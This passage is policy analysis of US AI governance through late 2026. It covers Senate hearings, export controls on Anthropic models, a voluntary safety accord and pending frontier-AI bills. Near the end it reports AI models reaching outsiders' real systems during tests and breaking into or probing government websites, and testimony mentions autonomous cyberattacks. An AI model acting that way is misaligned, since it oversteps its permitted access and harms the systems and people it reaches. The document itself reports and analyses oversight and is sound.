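The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section, and the government has other powers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) described this as a directive to halt foreign use. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reported that, in practice, it forced both models out of public access altogether.

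Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general availability. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved the wider launch. Officials had not yet finished the voluntary framework, which they reportedly completed in early August and did not publish.

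In October, Adam Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, meaning that it works like one in practice but isn't one in law. He noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Conner is a vice president of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and wrote its earlier article, so the two articles are not independent judgements. But the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in June.

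The label partly fits. OpenAI changed a launch because the government asked, and it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. But it did not need a permit, and no published rule would have made an open launch illegal. Two cases within a month are also weak evidence of a settled system. Under a statutory licence, a company would at least have known the standard and had a procedure to rely on. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The secret benchmark supports this criticism, because a developer cannot easily challenge a test it has not seen.

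### What binds developers in December 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented this as a change of term, and the order imposes no duties on developers. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and exempted existing rules, contracts and grants.

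The same day, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed an accord with Trump on safety controls. Companies that train frontier models are to monitor them for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no regulatory requirements, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

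In early December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Under the accord each company hires its own auditor and, unlike in Altman's 2023 proposal, no regulator backs the audit.

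Congress has passed few laws on AI since 2023. The main ones are:

- the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request;
- the budget act of 4 July 2025, from which the Senate had removed the moratorium. It contains money for government AI projects;
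- the annual defence authorisation acts, whose AI sections mostly direct the Pentagon's own work. The act for 2026, for example, set up a committee on the military implications of more advanced AI.

None of these measures creates licensing or general oversight of AI developers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored, regulates only the people who publish one kind of harmful content and the platforms that host it. It places no duty on a company that trains and releases a frontier model. The strongest federal constraint on a release is therefore the government's power over exports, which Congress did not design for reviewing AI models. States can still pass their own AI laws, because Congress has not preempted them.

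### The bills of late 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. By early December, members had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws.

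Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the proposal that would introduce licensing. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas under a simple blocking power they could release it unless the government intervened. Independent verification organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues thought the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. It would also give the practice a statutory basis, which it has so far lacked.

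Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations for testing but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who co-led the original version, has not formally joined the new one. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with support from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use, which the Risk Evaluation Act does not cover. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions affect third parties. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

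The table compares the 2023 framework with the Risk Evaluation Act, the MONITOR Act and the executive's review.

| | Whom it covers | Who tests | Who can block a release | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 framework | Developers of general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses | The developer, subject to audits by an oversight body | The oversight body, by refusing or withdrawing a licence | None; it was an outline and never a bill |
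| Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The Energy Department, with outside experts where feasible | Nobody on the basis of test results; a developer that refuses to take part may not deploy | A bill, not enacted |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced AI models | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, by withholding approval | A bill, not enacted |
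| Executive's review | Developers of models that the NSA director designates for their cyber abilities | Federal agencies, with a classified benchmark | Nobody under the June order; in practice the administration has used requests and export controls | An executive order that makes review voluntary, and separate export-control powers |

None of these proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, so Hawley, Blumenthal, Schiff and the others will have to reintroduce theirs. The Democratic majorities will be able to give them hearings and floor time, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

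## Did the hearings advance safety-focused governance?

Marcus, who testified beside Altman in May 2023, wrote in May 2025 that "almost none of what was discussed that day has come to fruition". The hearing had felt like the highlight of his life because nearly everybody in the room seemed to agree that regulating AI was important and should not wait. Two years later there was no national AI agency, no working system of international governance and no coherent federal response to AI-fuelled scams. Republicans had become far more resistant to regulation, and he thought the new administration was drowning out Hawley.

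Marcus also regretted believing Altman. While Altman was asking the Senate for rules, OpenAI was lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI Act. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) described a dramatic shift in tone towards little or no regulation. The forecaster Peter Wildeford observed that senators had moved from discussing how to rein AI in to how to build it out, and that Altman had switched position too. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted Wildeford in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, heard almost no mention of catastrophic risk in 2025 and none of existential risk. He guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. If so, Altman's 2023 request for licences is poor evidence of what OpenAI would have accepted in an actual bill.

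Marcus is still right about legislation in December 2026, but his account of the politics is out of date. Mowshowitz had expected the mood to change again, and it did. Hawley has since introduced the Risk Evaluation Act and held a hearing of his own, and federal officials now review some models before release. Marcus feared that Congress would stop the states from acting, but the Senate refused to. In September 2026 California's governor signed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Altman changed position again that month and joined Anthropic in pledging to slow the development of more capable models.

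### Leach's study of the six hearings

Marcus thought the first hearing had gone well and that Congress had failed to follow it up. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, finds fault with the hearings themselves. She analysed all six, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. After sorting the witnesses by affiliation, she coded passages of one to six lines by theme, looking for beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up. She identified three:

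- AI will bring vast benefits. Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer or deal with climate change, but Blumenthal later listed both among AI's productive uses without that caveat.
- AI is inevitable. Dally and Booker both said that the genie was out of the bottle.
- AI serves the nation. Coons wanted AI that would strengthen democracy and open markets against the Chinese system.

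Leach argues that these beliefs make present harms seem worth accepting and strict limits seem futile or un-American. Industry can then influence regulation before anyone drafts it.

Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix covers all 21 witnesses. It lists eight only under the technology industry, three (Marcus, Bengio and Mitchell) under both industry and research, and two (Toner and Saunders) as formerly of the industry. Industry's share is therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on whether the last two groups count, and the higher figure includes some of the companies' sharpest critics as their representatives. The senators heard a great deal from industry, but Leach's word "overwhelmingly" is too strong.

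She illustrates each belief with quotations and does not count how often it came up. The five witnesses she quotes all testified at hearings held before the one in September 2024, where Toner and others disputed some of these beliefs. Toner told Hawley, for example, that companies used competition with China as an "all-purpose excuse" to avoid regulation.

Leach studied language and does not trace any provision of a bill to it, which matters in Blumenthal's case. She writes that neither he nor Altman would consider regulation to slow AI down or limit the power of its developers. Both rejected a general pause, but they also supported licences that a regulator could refuse, which would limit a developer's power considerably. In the passage she quotes, Blumenthal compares AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. He was predicting that a pause would not happen, but he also wanted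 someone to enforce rules. Her criticism is stronger if narrowed to the point that the senators seldom asked whether companies should be building such general systems at all.

### How much of the record concerned severe risks?

Severe risks dominated two of the six hearings, in July 2023 and September 2024. They came up in May 2023 mainly because Kennedy, asking the witnesses for concrete rules, told them to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. Altman proposed his licence and his self-copying test in response. Marcus asked for more funding for AI safety research, on both short-term and long-term problems. The most influential proposal of the hearings therefore came from a discussion of extinction, although most of that morning's questions were about nearer problems.

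### The hearing of 17 September 2024

The last hearing looked most closely at how AI companies handle safety. Toner had served on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit from 2021 to 2023. According to Hendrix's transcript, she said the public often dismissed artificial general intelligence (AGI) as science fiction or marketing, while the leading companies were seriously trying to build it. She said many of their staff thought they might succeed within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Many of these staff, she said, also believed that success could at worst lead to human extinction.

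Blumenthal asked what had taught her that a company's internal safeguards are fragile when money is at stake. Confidentiality obligations limited her answer, so she gave examples already reported in the press. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. OpenAI had launched a later model the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it. People inside OpenAI had worried that the company could not fully carry out the safety work it had promised.

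She recommended six measures: transparency requirements, research on evaluating AI and making it safe, independent audits, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and clearer liability. She called them basic first steps and did not include licensing.

Saunders researched how to understand and control AI systems at OpenAI for three years before resigning in February 2024. He testified from first-hand knowledge that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Managers often agreed release dates with customers before deciding how much safety work to do. He said OpenAI's newest model was the first to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. He put the chance of something catastrophically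 dangerous within about three years at 10% or more, though this is one researcher's estimate.

Saunders wanted compulsory testing by outsiders before and after release, with the results shared, and extra requirements once a model reached a dangerous level of ability. He also supported the independent oversight body in the 2023 framework.

Harris had worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company Meta, which had since disbanded both teams. He argued that voluntary restraint fails because a less responsible competitor moves in. When Facebook cut back on viral videos in 2018, he said, TikTok took the opportunity. While advising on California bills, he had seen lobbyists get legislators to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute. He asked for licensing, liability and labels on AI-generated content, with no exemption for models whose weights are public.

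Kennedy asked what good licensing would do. Harris compared it to licensing in law and medicine, where people who break the profession's code can no longer practise. When asked what the code for AI should contain, he offered general principles, such as that systems should not harm or discriminate against people. A regulator would need much more specific standards to decide whether a particular model is safe.

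Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google and was now at the AI company Hugging Face, disagreed with the emphasis on AGI. She did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system, and she preferred systems built for particular tasks, which are easier to test and control. She asked for federal research funding and for rules requiring developers to document their work, because the field still lacked a mature science of how training data affects a model's output. She also suggested that government experts could sign confidentiality agreements and work inside companies or audit them.

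Harris thought the disagreement over AGI mattered little for policy. At conferences run by Russell's laboratory, he had met hundreds of researchers trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity, and they wanted much the same laws as he did for bias and deepfakes. He said he was excited to see the framework's legislative text. Blumenthal hoped it would be available "very, very shortly", but no bill followed.

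### Did the hearing lead to the whistleblower bill?

Saunders told the senators that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, and that those who refused would lose their equity. Toner explained that existing law offered little help because whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and with so few rules for AI, a dangerous practice might break no law. Mitchell said that anyone thinking of coming forward was alone against a wealthy company and its lawyers.

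In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which deals with much of this. It would protect workers who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if their employer has broken no law. It would also protect those who report security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system, and no employment contract could waive these protections. Hawley, Blackburn and Klobuchar, who had all questioned the witnesses in September, were among the co-sponsors. The bill does not create the expert point of contact in government that Saunders had requested.

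The bill's origins lie mostly outside the hearing. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) traces it to the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024 and to an open letter a few weeks later, in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind demanded a "right to warn". Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about the agreements on 1 August, more than six weeks before the hearing. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Trahan also questioned OpenAI about whistleblowers that month (The Verge, *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record*, 2024). When Grassley and Coons announced the bill, Coons's office gave restrictive agreements of this kind as the reason (*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The hearing may have helped win over some co-sponsors, but Grassley was already pursuing the issue.

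In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical whistleblower protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) described this as the proposal's best chance of a vote.

### What did the hearings cause?

The hearings' most direct product was a public record, including sworn statements that Altman made only after the subcommittee called him. In September 2024, Hawley read Toner a passage in which Altman said that OpenAI tests any new system extensively before release, brings in outside experts and has independent audits, and he asked her whether this was accurate. Toner said one could accurately describe the company's work that way, but the question was how much was enough and who decided. Altman's assurance had been too general to be proved false. Critics had more success with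 his statements on licensing, because in 2025 they could show that he had reversed himself, though there is little sign that the reversal hurt him.

The partnership between Blumenthal and Hawley may matter more. It outlasted the change of party control that ended their joint leadership of the subcommittee. Blumenthal also became convinced during the 2023 hearings that a regulator was needed, so the testimony could plausibly have led to the framework, and the framework to the Risk Evaluation Act. But both senators are former state attorneys general who distrust large technology companies, and they might well have worked together on AI without the hearings.

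Several ideas from the hearings returned in 2026, often proposed by different people. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to stop unsafe models, along with preemption of state laws. Mitchell's suggestion to place government experts inside companies resembles a provision of the SAFE AI Act. Altman proposed independent audits in 2023 and OpenAI accepted them in the accord of September 2026, which is a direct link to the hearings. For the other ideas, the only evidence of a link is that the proposals are similar. Legislators did not need the subcommittee to learn about approval before sale, because regulators had long used it for drugs and aircraft.

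Some witnesses praised the subcommittee's work. Toner commended its "sustained focus" and Harris called the framework promising, though witnesses tend to be polite to the senators who invite them. Gizmodo's *Congress asks if the AI business would like to regulate itself* was less favorable, and described the first hearing as mostly calm and friendly after a charm offensive by Altman.

Opponents of regulation objected to the direction of the debate. Americans for Prosperity had opposed licensing from the start, and in 2025 Cruz called even standards a "code word for regulation", according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. Their objection is hard to sustain as a complaint about the hearings' results, because Congress adopted none of the rules they feared.

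### Hearings or incidents?

A rival explanation for Congress's renewed interest in 2026, and one that fits the timing much better, is that AI hacking incidents and warnings from company staff prompted it. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had reached outsiders' real systems during a test. Later that month, Lau and colleagues report, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into or probed government websites in the United States and Australia. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the hacking in their request for a vote, and the headline of Solender's report attributed the bipartisan moment to "AI panic".

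Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act a year before the incidents, so the incidents did not prompt it. Saunders had also warned them in 2024 about systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own. The most likely effect of the hearings is that the two senators already had a bill when the incidents alarmed other senators.

Even together, the bill and the alarm were not enough. Trump still opposed regulation, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive. That September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. By the end of the month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiators might not even be able to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.
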